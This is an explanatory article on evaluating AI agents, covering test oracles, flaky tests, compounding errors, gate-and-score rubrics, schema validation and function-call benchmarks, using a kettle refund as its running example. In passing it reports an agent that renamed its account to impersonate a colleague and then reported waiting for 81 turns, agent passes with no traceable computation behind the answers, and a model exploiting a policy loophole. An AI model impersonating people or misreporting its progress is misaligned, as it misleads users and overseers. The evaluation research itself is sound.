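# Why AI agents are harder to test than ordinary software, and how to evaluate their structured and open-ended outputs

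## What a software test relies on and what an agent changes

A software test runs a program under chosen conditions and checks whether it behaves correctly. Developers automate most of their tests so they can rerun them after every change to the code. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a database or a payment service and reacting to the results until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and prepare reports, and they need a way to check whether the work is good before they rely on it. Software testing methods only partly carry over, because an agent given the same job twice may do it differently each time, and both results may be fine.

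Suppose a shop sells a kettle for 48.00 euros and owes a refund to the customer who bought one under order number 4417. The shop's AI support agent must issue the refund through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It must also write a one-page report for a manager on 12 complaint tickets about the kettle, 5 of which mention a leaking lid. Only the refund looks like something a conventional test could check.

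### A conventional test

A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020), a newsletter essay, gives the very short example `assert mult(2,3) == 6`, which runs a multiplication function on one pair of inputs and compares the output with a value the programmer worked out beforehand.

An API test does the same with a request to a service. Before any agent came into it, the shop's developers might have tested the refund service like this:

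```
reply = post("/refunds", order=4417, amount="48.00", currency="EUR")
assert reply.status == 201
assert reply.body["order"] == 4417
assert reply.body["amount"] == "48.00"
```

The code sends one fixed request to a practice copy of the service. It then checks the reply's status code (201 is the standard web code for "created") and the values of two fields.

This is only useful if the service is repeatable, meaning that the same request against the same starting data always gets the same reply. Otherwise, a tester can't tell whether the latest code change caused a failure. Somebody also has to know the right reply in advance, which is easy when the order record contains the price. The range of possible requests has to be small enough to sample sensibly. The service accepts only an order number, an amount and a currency, so a tester can list the awkward cases (a negative amount, an unknown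 order, an order that already has a refund) in an afternoon. Finally, a developer has to be able to trace a failure to the code. If the reply contains 84.00, the developer can step through the program, find the line that swapped the digits, fix it, and run the same test again to confirm the repair.

### The oracle problem and flaky tests

Ordinary software does not always meet these conditions either. Knowing the right answer is often the hardest part of testing it. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle, and find that the first three are usually easy to set up. Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. It returns false for 1900, and to judge that correct, the tester must know that a century year is a leap year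 only if it is divisible by 400.

For many programs, nobody knows the correct output, or finding it takes too much work. Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" in 1982, and the difficulty is now called the oracle problem. For example, engineers simulate airflow over a new wing because they don't already know how the air will behave.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) is the standard survey and collects 694 publications. It defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a sequence, *a*, of actions on a system and observations of it, and returns true, false or, for some sequences, no result. It compares any real oracle D with an imaginary one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer. D is *sound* if it accepts only correct behaviour (D(a) implies G(a)) and *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour (G(a) implies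 D(a)). In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

A false pass is a bad output that the oracle accepts, and a false fail is a good output that it rejects. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls them the miss and the false alarm, and treats every oracle as a heuristic that is sometimes wrong. If the refund test checked only the status code, it would pass an incorrect refund of 480.00 euros. The actual test compares the amount as text, so it would fail a correct reply of "48.0".

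Testers have partial remedies. They can assert a property that any right answer must have, compare two related runs, or run two independent programs and treat disagreement as a warning. But Barr and colleagues found that in most industrial testing, the tester has no formal specification or automated oracle and checks the behaviour by hand, so software testing relied on human judgement long before testers had to evaluate machine-written reports.

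Repeatability has exceptions too. Regression tests check that new changes haven't broken existing behaviour. Ziftci and Cavalcanti of Google describe a key assumption behind them, which is that a test will either always pass or always fail if nothing is modified. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code is called *flaky*. Possible causes include threads running in a different order, an unreliable machine, or a faulty third-party library.

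*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16% of the tests had some flakiness. Yet about 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. This can happen when real breakages are rare, because even a low rate of flaky results then causes most new failures. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so perhaps 15 would fail in each run because of flakiness, and developers sometimes dismissed real failures as flaky. Google let engineers mark a test so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. For a 15-minute test, this delays the report of a real fault by half an hour.

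Still, developers can usually isolate this kind of variation from the rest of the program. AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* describes how they hide the clock, the database or the random number generator behind an interface and substitute a *test double*, a stand-in that returns the same thing every time. With an agent, however, the variation comes from the language model, which produces the behavior the test is meant to check. Replacing the model with a double that returns a canned reply makes the test repeatable, but the test no longer checks that behavior.

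### The vocabulary of an agent evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines most of the terms commonly used in testing agents. A *task* is one test case, with its inputs and its criteria for success. In the refund example, the inputs are a customer's message about order 4417 and a copy of the shop's database that lists the order as paid. The criterion is that exactly one refund of 48.00 euros exists at the end. A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at a task. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results.

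The *end state*, which Anthropic calls the outcome, is the condition of the database, files or other environment when the trial ends, regardless of what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the end state depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

A *grader* is the code, person or model that scores a trial. It serves the same purpose as the oracle in software testing. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up tasks, runs trials, applies graders and adds up scores.

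*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent as a software system in which a model makes the central decisions and ordinary code carries out its actions, tracks progress and communicates with outside services. A test score therefore applies to the whole system. If the shop changes the model, rewords the instructions or changes a tool's description, it has a different agent to test.

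### How an agent weakens each assumption

A software test relies on repeatability, which an agent usually lacks because its language model normally picks words with some randomness. Given the same refund request, the agent may look up order 4417 and refund it at once in one trial, ask the customer for a photograph of the fault in another, and misread the order number in a third. The same test can therefore pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. Developers usually fix a flaky test by finding the source of the variation and removing it, but doing so here would remove much of what makes the agent useful.

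Agents also lack a single expected answer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request has a range of acceptable responses, and what is acceptable may depend on the reader. A report on the kettle could open with the leaking lid, go through the complaints by date, or start with what the manager should do next. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, conclude that assertions of the form "expected == actual" must be replaced, or at least supplemented with other methods, when the output is natural language. The steps an agent takes can vary too. It may be right to check the returns policy either before or after opening the order.

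In conventional software, the refund rule is a line of code, perhaps `days_since_delivery <= 30`, and the computer applies it the same way each time. An agent may instead get the rule as written policy, such as "refund faulty goods within 30 days unless the customer caused the damage." This leaves unclear whether the 30 days run from order or delivery, and whether limescale in a kettle counts as damage by the customer. Two careful people could disagree, but a grader has to pick one answer. Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was handling a flight booking and found a loophole in the written policy that got the user a better result, but the evaluation marked the trial as a failure. Anthropic counts this as a limit of the test, which is fair from the user's point of view, though an airline might well have agreed with the grader.

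Accepting prose also widens the range of inputs. A customer can write in any language, sound angry, or put two order numbers in one sentence, and testers cannot quickly list all the awkward cases. For ordinary code, testers at least have agreed measures of coverage, such as the share of lines or branches that the tests execute. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, so teams judge for themselves when they have enough tasks.

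Agents also change things outside themselves. Ordinary programs do too, and testers handle this by resetting the system to a known state before each test. That works for a practice database, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a message sent outside one can't be unsent. They also describe a failure that could easily happen with the refund. The agent sends the request and the service pays out, but the network loses the reply. The agent sees no confirmation and tries again, and the customer receives 96.00 euros. Conventional software guards against this with an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeat. But an agent writes its request afresh on each attempt, perhaps with slightly different wording in the reason field, and a key computed from the original content may no longer match. Wang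 and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. A test that reads only the agent's closing message would miss the duplicate, since the message would report a successful refund.

Failures are also harder to trace in an agent, because a stack trace doesn't identify mistakes such as a badly chosen search term. Ge and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic's own research agent, which delegates searches to several helper agents and combines what they find. Users reported that it missed information that was easy to find. Until the developers began recording each run in detail, they could not tell whether the agent wrote poor queries, chose poor sources or ran into broken tools.

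The cause of a failure may also come long before its visible symptom. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, with a median gap of another 67% of the run before the symptom appeared. An instance of Claude annotated the runs, with high confidence in only 38 records, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The pattern is still believable, and one recorded run from a simulated company illustrates it. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

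### Errors that compound

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, persists in an agent's working material, where later steps reuse it as though it were correct. Suppose the support agent writes down order 4471 instead of 4417. It can then look up the price of that order, refund that amount, and confirm that the refund went through. Each later step is correct given the one before, but the refund goes to the wrong customer.

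A simple calculation shows why task length matters. Suppose a task has N necessary steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If errors are independent and the agent can never undo them, the whole task succeeds with probability pᴺ. For a 20-step task, that is about 36% when p is 95% and about 82% when p is 99%. So a difference of four percentage points per step, which would be hard to notice by watching single steps, separates an agent that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. Wang and colleagues note that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

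Real agents do not fit either assumption very well. First, they recover from errors. For example, when a tool returns "order not found", the agent checks the order number again. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but repairs half of its mistakes, unrepaired errors remain on 2.5% of steps, and the 20-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. If it repairs four mistakes in five, it succeeds 82% of the time, the same as an agent that errs on only 1% of steps.

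It is less clear how often agents recover. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured this for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of tool use over many turns. A stronger model judged the runs and found that the agent later recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps. In the same calculation, that recovery rate raises 36% only to about 44%. A leading model may do much better, but we shouldn't assume so. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while the strongest corrected 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Agents usually have tools that can show them something is wrong, but the models in this comparison did not.

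An agent's steps also aren't independent, and a failure is often more likely after an earlier one. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain some of that gap, since they make both the first failure and the next more likely. Better evidence that errors lead to more errors comes from experiments in which researchers planted wrong outputs in a model's history and saw its later accuracy drop.

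To show how much recovery matters, Wang and colleagues built a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% survive. These rates were chosen for illustration, not measured. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law, which seems right. In a simulated vending-machine business that the survey discusses, most runs of capable models made a profit, while a few fell into a loop and rarely recovered. An average success rate per step would not have predicted that split, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps cannot replace testing an agent on the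 whole task.

### From the refund to the report

What an agent produces also affects how hard the agent is to test. The refund request is a *structured output*, which has a fixed format with fields that a program can read. A few lines of code can check that one refund exists, for order 4417, of 48.00 euros. The report is an *open-ended output*, which can take many acceptable forms, and code can't determine whether it would help the manager.

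Computer code lies between these two extremes. Thousands of different programs can correctly sort a list, but a computer can run any of them and check the result, so their behaviour is nearly as easy to test as the refund. Whether another programmer could understand and maintain the code is closer to the question about the report. Anthropic therefore describes evaluating coding agents with tests for correctness and a model judge, meaning a language model that grades the output, for quality.

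Most real jobs produce both structured and open-ended output. The report contains facts that a program or a patient reader can verify. If 5 of the 12 tickets mention the lid, a report that says 7 is wrong, however well it reads. The refund usually comes with a message to the customer, and Anthropic's sample evaluation of a refund agent includes both a check on the refund record and a criterion about showing empathy for the customer's frustration. A request to refund 48.00 euros on order 4471 has every field in place, but its format doesn't guarantee that the refund makes sense.

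### The parts that remain ordinary software

Much of an agent system is conventional code, and the usual testing methods work on it as well as ever. Ma and colleagues divide applications built on language models into three layers. The outer shell contains the interfaces and the code that calls tools and handles retries and timeouts. The middle layer assembles the text sent to the model and tracks the state of the work. The core is the model itself. Unit and integration tests apply directly to the shell, partly to the middle layer, and hardly at all to the core.

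The shop therefore still needs the API test from the beginning of the section. It also needs tests that the service refuses a refund larger than the price, that a second request with the same idempotency key pays nothing, and that the program passes the order number from the model's request to the service unchanged. These tests should use a canned reply in place of the model, because they check the code around it. They also help developers trace errors to that code. Ma and colleagues describe how a formatting error in the shell can produce a faulty prompt and then a strange answer, which a developer could easily blame on the model.

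*The Horizon Gap* reports a study of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications. Tools and workflows took up more than 70% of the testing effort, while the planning that the model directs received under 5% and the prompts under 1%. A test suite with those proportions could pass in full even if the agent refunds the wrong order. Some of those teams may well examine the model's behaviour outside their test suites, but Huo and colleagues note that developers often inspect transcripts in separate monitoring tools and rarely turn what they see into automated checks.

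## Writing down what counts as a pass

Before anyone can write a test for the kettle job, someone has to decide what the agent must get right. A grader needs a more definite standard than "Sort out the refund and report on the complaints", though that may be enough for an experienced employee. The first step is to split the task into separate requirements, each small enough to fail for only one reason, and ask how many acceptable answers each has.

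Some requirements have a single right answer. Others allow many answers that share a property a program can check, such as fitting on one page. The rest concern a quality, such as clarity, that a person or a model has to judge. For the shop's two jobs, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Acceptable answers | What to inspect | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund** | | | |
| Exactly one refund exists for order 4417, of 48.00 euros | One | End state | Code check |
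| No other order has changed | One | End state | Code check |
| The agent verified the customer's identity before paying | Many, with a checkable property | Transcript | Code check |
| The message to the customer names the order | Many, with a checkable property | Message | Code check |
| The message is clear and friendly | A quality to judge | Message | Model judge |
| **Report** | | | |
| The file opens and fills no more than one page | Many, with a checkable property | File | Code check |
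| The report says that 5 of the 12 tickets mention a leaking lid | One | File | Model finds the figure, code compares it with 5 |
| Every complaint in the report appears in a ticket | Many, with a checkable property | File and tickets | Model judge |
| The manager could decide what to do next | A quality to judge | File | Person, or a model judge that people have checked |

A check should be as strict as the facts allow. Anthropic's illustrative evaluation of a refund agent requires a refund of at most 100. For order 4417, that check would accept 84.00 euros. The shop knows the price, so its check should require 48.00. A schema check would accept either amount because it checks only the format.

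*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 233 tasks in a similar way, into those that code can score, those that need a model judge, and hybrids. Each task also has an "artifact contract" that lists the files the agent must produce and a validity test for each file. Judged tasks need such a contract too, because the model judge sometimes gave points to empty outputs in pilot runs, and a later audit of the main results removed 143 positive scores that the evidence from the runs did not support.

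### What to inspect

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things a grader can look at: the agent's answer, the finished artefact (such as the report file), the state of the environment, and the agent's work from start to finish.

The agent's answer is the easiest thing to check, but it may reveal little about what the agent did. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) ran four leading models on simulated banking tasks. The agent reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts at the single-turn tasks, but in 173 of those it left required actions undone, and a grader that checked only the decision would have passed them.

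An artefact has the opposite weakness, since the work exists but doesn't show how the agent produced it. An agent that read only three of the twelve tickets and guessed "five" would write the same sentence about the lid as one that read them all.

The end state shows whether the money moved, if the check is detailed enough. In one Bank-World task, the agent has to divide 40,000 dollars among three business partners. In fifteen attempts, it paid out exactly 40,000 dollars but gave one partner 165 dollars too much and the other two too little. All fifteen would have passed a check on the total. The check also has to detect changes that should not have happened. WorkBench, a benchmark in Xu and colleagues' survey, compares five whole databases with their correct final state and counts unwanted side effects.

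Even a perfect end state doesn't show that the agent had permission. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, a customer wants to keep part of the proceeds of a truck sale for payroll but hasn't said how much. The right amount is 6,000 dollars, but the grader fails an agent that guesses that amount without asking, and only the transcript shows whether it asked.

Not every evaluation needs to grade the whole course of the work. Anthropic tried checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls and found it too rigid, because an agent can do a task well in different ways. A looser method is to list a few events that must happen and a few that must not. ToolSandbox, another benchmark in the survey, calls these milestones and minefields, and a trial scores zero if any minefield event occurs. In the kettle example, checking the end state should be enough to grade most of the refund, and checking the file should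 be enough to grade most of the report. The transcript matters for steps that are requirements in themselves, such as the identity check.

### Combining the results

The strictest way to combine the results is to require every criterion to pass. This suits a short list of essentials, but it treats a missing apology like a missing refund. The usual alternative is a weighted sum. If criterion *i* has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 otherwise, then

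score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Some rubrics add penalty criteria with negative weights, which lower the top of the fraction but do not count towards the bottom.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training models with rubric scores, identifies the main weakness of this formula as *compensation*, where a response misses a critical criterion but makes up the lost points on easier ones. Suppose the agent refunds 480.00 euros in trial A but writes a charming letter. In trial B, it refunds the correct 48.00 euros but writes two curt lines.

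| Criterion | Weight | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund is correct | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ticket is closed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Message names the order | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Message says when the money will arrive | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Message apologises | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Message is clear and friendly | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | 100 | **70** | **55** |
| **Same sum, with a gate on the refund** | | **0** | **55** |

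The weighted sum ranks the trial that lost the shop 432 euros above the one that completed the task. With a pass mark of 60, trial A passes and trial B fails. Giving the refund more weight helps, but its weight must exceed half the total to guarantee that every correct refund outranks every wrong one. Even with a refund weight of 60, trial A could score 40 points, which would raise the agent's average over many trials.

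A *gate* removes this problem. It is a mandatory check that sets the whole score to zero if it fails, so the other criteria count only if it passes. This is called gate-and-score.

The problem is common in practice. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gave 16 models 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. In one, the model is asked to draft a performance plan for an employee who turns out to be a protected whistleblower. An output scores zero if it fails any of the task's mandatory criteria, and the best model met them all on 27.9% of tasks. Outputs that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, so a plain average would have given substantial credit to polished work on the wrong problem.

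Gates come in several forms. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, describes a rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, that gives a score of zero if any critical check fails and otherwise averages the non-critical checks. Under that rule, a correct refund that met none of the other criteria would score zero, the same as a wrong refund. *PPT-Eval* limits the penalty for non-critical failures to 0.3, so the correct refund would score at least 0.7. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that caps the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical check. For a yes-or-no check, this is the same as a gate, but the cap also works when a critical check gives a partial score such as 0.4.

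Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and it should score higher. The shop can give partial credit and still have a gate on the refund if it separates harm from unfinished work. Any wrong refund would fail the gate, and issuing the right one would earn weighted credit. An agent that stops halfway would then get a low score, and one that wrongly refunds 480.00 euros would get zero.

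The scoring rule can change which agent looks better. On the single-turn tasks in Bank-World, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus completed more attempts in full (84 of 200 against 77). These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a team choosing between the two agents would have picked a different one depending on whether it looked at the average score or the share of full passes, so both are worth reporting.

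### The scoring of Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) applies these ideas on a large scale. It contains 1,490 tasks, some still awaiting final review, in 55 fields from machining to radiology. Most come from projects that professionals had already completed. The agent works on a virtual machine and leaves its files in an output folder. A scoring program then compares them with reference files or a rubric and returns a number from 0 to 1.

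Gate-and-score is the most common pattern. In one set of tasks, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool that mills a part out of a solid block. The gate is a simulation that checks for collisions. If the path passes, the program samples 10,000 points on the simulated surface, compares them with the reference part, and computes

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

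A point within 0.3 mm counts in both terms and gets full credit, while one 1 mm off gets only 0.30. If 60% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 90% are within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69. If the tool collides with something, the score is 0, however close the shape is.

Gates can also hide useful information. In a music task, the agent must turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot of the notation software. Pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and instruments and layout for 10% each, but the total is zero if any file is missing. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file without a confirmed printed score or screenshot and got 0, so its grade doesn't show whether the notes were right. Reporting the result of each check alongside the total would preserve that information, at least for the checks that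 can still run.

The penalty for failing a gate should depend on what the gate protects. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, sort the gates in this benchmark into three kinds. Critical gates protect the work itself, process gates enforce a rule about method, and administrative gates concern packaging, such as a missing label in a file. They re-graded runs by five agents to look for good work that had failed only on packaging, and found none, because every candidate also had wrong values. The strict packaging rules therefore did little harm there, but I would not count on the same result for a new set of tasks.

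Code grades 93.2% of the benchmark task types that Sun and colleagues examined, and they reject any task whose only proposed test is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. A benchmark can leave out work that is hard to grade with code, but the shop can't leave out the report, because its manager still needs it.

Most of these programs inspect the finished files, so they can miss how the agent produced them. Sediqin and colleagues traced the values in passing answers back through the transcripts. They found no traceable computation behind 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. Those passes are weak evidence that the agent can do the work, though they don't prove that it meant to cheat.

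### Four tests of a good task

Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a trial. The kettle report could easily fail this test. Suppose the rubric requires the report to lead with the main problem, and a customer reports a scald in one ticket. One expert would expect the lid to come first because it is the most common complaint, while another would expect the scald because it is the most serious. The shop has to either choose one order, perhaps by telling the agent to put safety problems first, or accept both.

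The agent must also have a way of knowing everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. If the shop's rubric rewards a recommendation, the request should ask for one. The task needn't give away the solution, though. Maloo deliberately doesn't tell the model what kind of problem it faces, but the source material contains every fact a professional would need to work it out. Likewise, the customer's message needn't mention the 30-day limit on refunds if the agent can read the policy.

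A reference answer, a known good solution, should pass every grader. A pass proves that the task is possible, which helps diagnose the problem when every trial fails. Anthropic says a zero pass rate over many trials is most often a sign of a broken task. But all 32 attempts at one Bank-World task scored zero even though its reference solution got full marks. In the failure that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read the amount already borrowed on a loan but mistakenly left it out of the calculation. One reference answer can't show that the graders accept other good solutions, so the shop should try at least two reports with different structures.

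It should also try an agent that does nothing. Rupawalla did this for all 50 tasks, and the mandatory checks forced a score of zero in 45. The agent could not have received full marks on any of the other five, but it could have received up to 0.9 on one of them if the model judge had scored leniently.

Finally, the tasks should include cases where the agent should not act. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced an agent that searches for almost everything. The shop's tests need customers who ask for a refund after the deadline, or for an order that the shop has already refunded. Checking that no refund was issued is not enough in these cases, because an agent that ignored the customer would pass. In a Bank-World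 task about confidential information, Grok 4.7 kept the secret but finished the customer briefing it was allowed to write in only 1 of 8 attempts, while Gemini finished it in all 8. So the shop's task should also require a reply that explains the refusal and tells the customer how to appeal.

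## Checking API calls, data and end states

A program can check the agent's refund at four levels, each stricter than the last: whether the request parses, whether it fits the schema, whether its values are right, and whether the right thing then happened in the shop's systems. The agent writes the request in JSON, a text format for data with named fields inside braces:

```
{"order": 4417, "amount": "48.00", "currency": "EUR"}
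```

Text parses if a program can turn it into data, which a missing brace prevents. A schema is a formal description of the fields, their types and the values they may take. In shorthand, the shop's schema might be:

```
order      whole number, required
amount     text, required: digits, a point, two digits
currency   "EUR" or "GBP", optional, default "EUR"
```

Each faulty request below gets one level further than the one above it.

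| What the agent sends | Parses | Fits the schema | Right values | Right end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"order": 4417, "amount": "48.00"` | No | | | |
| `{"order": 4417, "amount": "48 euros"}` | Yes | No | | |
| `{"order": 4471, "amount": "48.00"}` | Yes | Yes | No | |
| `{"order": 4417, "amount": "48.00"}`, sent twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same request, sent once and paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

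In the fourth row, neither copy of the request contains a mistake, but the customer receives 96.00 euros. Only the last column shows whether the refund went well. The weaker checks still help a developer see where a failed trial went wrong, and they take almost no effort to run.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can rule out the first two faults before the request exists. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema and blocks the others. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

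p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A

for an allowed token, and zero for any other.

Suppose the model has written `"amount": "48` and assigns a probability of 70% to " euros", 20% to a decimal point and 10% to a zero. The schema allows only a digit or a decimal point here, so the program blocks " euros" and rescales the other two to 67% and 33%. This prevents "48 euros", but the model can still pick the zero and write 480.00, which fits the schema as well as 48.00. The schema would also accept order number 4471 in place of 4417, since both are whole numbers. A developer could restrict the schema in each conversation to that customer's orders, but a customer with two orders could still get a refund on the wrong one.

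In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested two constrained-decoding tools on five small models and 14 tasks. Without the tools, the models' output fitted the schema on 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either tool, every model's output fitted it on all 14. Sometimes fixing the format was enough to correct the output. For example, two models had read the prices on a receipt correctly but written them as text where the schema required numbers, and the constraint fully corrected this.

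The schema did not help when a model misunderstood the task. One task required two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, and the schema accepted a list with one call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring checked only that each required field was present, so it gave this output full marks, which was a false pass.

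*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between well-formed and correct calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. Enforcing a schema on Qwen3-8B raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Llama and Mistral models already produced well-formed calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their share of correct calls by 0.0 points.

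Constraints can also do harm. In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Jaideep Ray tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and found that strict enforcement made every output valid but made the answers less accurate. Ray recommends reporting separately how many outputs are valid, how many are right, and how many are valid but wrong. The last figure matters most to the shop, because its refund service would reject an invalid request but pay a valid one for the wrong amount.

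### How often valid output is wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on a larger scale, with 21 models. Each record gives the model a source text, a question and a schema. In one record, the source is two Wikipedia paragraphs, and the question is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito had the same nationality. The model must return each director's name and nationality and a true-or-false answer. A program compares every field with a reference answer, and *value accuracy* is the share of reference fields that match exactly. An output that breaks the schema gets zero for all its values.

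The image and audio records use text transcripts, so that the benchmark tests extraction rather than sight or hearing. Harder schemas count for more in these averages:

| Source | Records | GPT-5.4: fits schema | GPT-5.4: value accuracy | Best value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) |
| Images | 209 | 92.0% | 54.6% | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) |
| Audio | 115 | 86.9% | 18.0% | 23.7% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |

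On the text records, GPT-5.4 got every field right only 48.6% of the time.

Some of the gap comes from strict scoring. A model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" gets no credit for that field. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words, Gemini-2.5-Flash's audio score rose from 23.7% to 46.4%. Errors may also have remained in about 3% of the text records after review. Other mismatches were real mistakes that a schema could not catch. In one meeting, the speakers discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35".

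The benchmark dates from April 2026 and tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible, so today's best models would probably score higher. Higher scores wouldn't make a schema check any better at detecting wrong values.

Singh and colleagues also ran three of the models on the audio records with the model's provider enforcing the schema. Value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points, but the share of GPT-5.4's outputs that fitted the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Commercial enforcement evidently does not always guarantee that outputs fit the schema, though in theory it should. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had already tested six constrained-decoding systems on 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in what they could handle. The shop should therefore validate every request even if its model provider promises valid JSON.

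### Matching function calls

A function call names a tool and supplies its arguments, so checking one means checking the choice of tool as well as the data. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, compare calls by their abstract syntax trees. The checker breaks each call down into a function name and a set of named arguments, then compares those parts instead of the raw text. These two calls give the same result:

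```
issue_refund(order=4417, amount="48.00")
issue_refund(amount="48.00", order=4417)
```

The reference can list several permitted values for an argument, such as different date formats. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a second method, used in version 3 of BFCL, that runs the call against a real API and compares the results.

Three offline parts of version 4 contain 4,441 prompts, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). The simplest prompts offer one function. Others require the model to choose among several functions or make several calls. In the "irrelevance" prompts, none of the functions fits, so the model should call nothing. There are also multi-turn conversations with simulated systems. Some of these conversations lack a function or a piece of information that the model needs.

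*Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each request, compared eight models on version 3 using a repaired checker. The best single model got 79.1% of the user-contributed prompts right. The study also split the conversations into single turns, ran every call and scored the state at the end of each turn. GPT-5.4 led on these turns with 77.3%. In 98 of the 745 turns with long contexts, every model failed before its first call because the harness had rebuilt the practice file system incorrectly.

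A total score gives developers little information about what to fix. *PluginEval* (2026) describes a benchmark that passes a request only if the model makes every required call with the correct arguments. It then sorts the failures into missing calls, wrong arguments and calls that the model should not have made. If the shop's agent often fails to call the refund tool, the tool's description may be unclear. If the agent calls the tool with the wrong order number, the developers should look at how it reads the customer's message.

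### Comparison rules

Any check on values needs a rule for when two values that look different count as the same. The right rule depends on what the field means, so a single rule will not work for the whole request.

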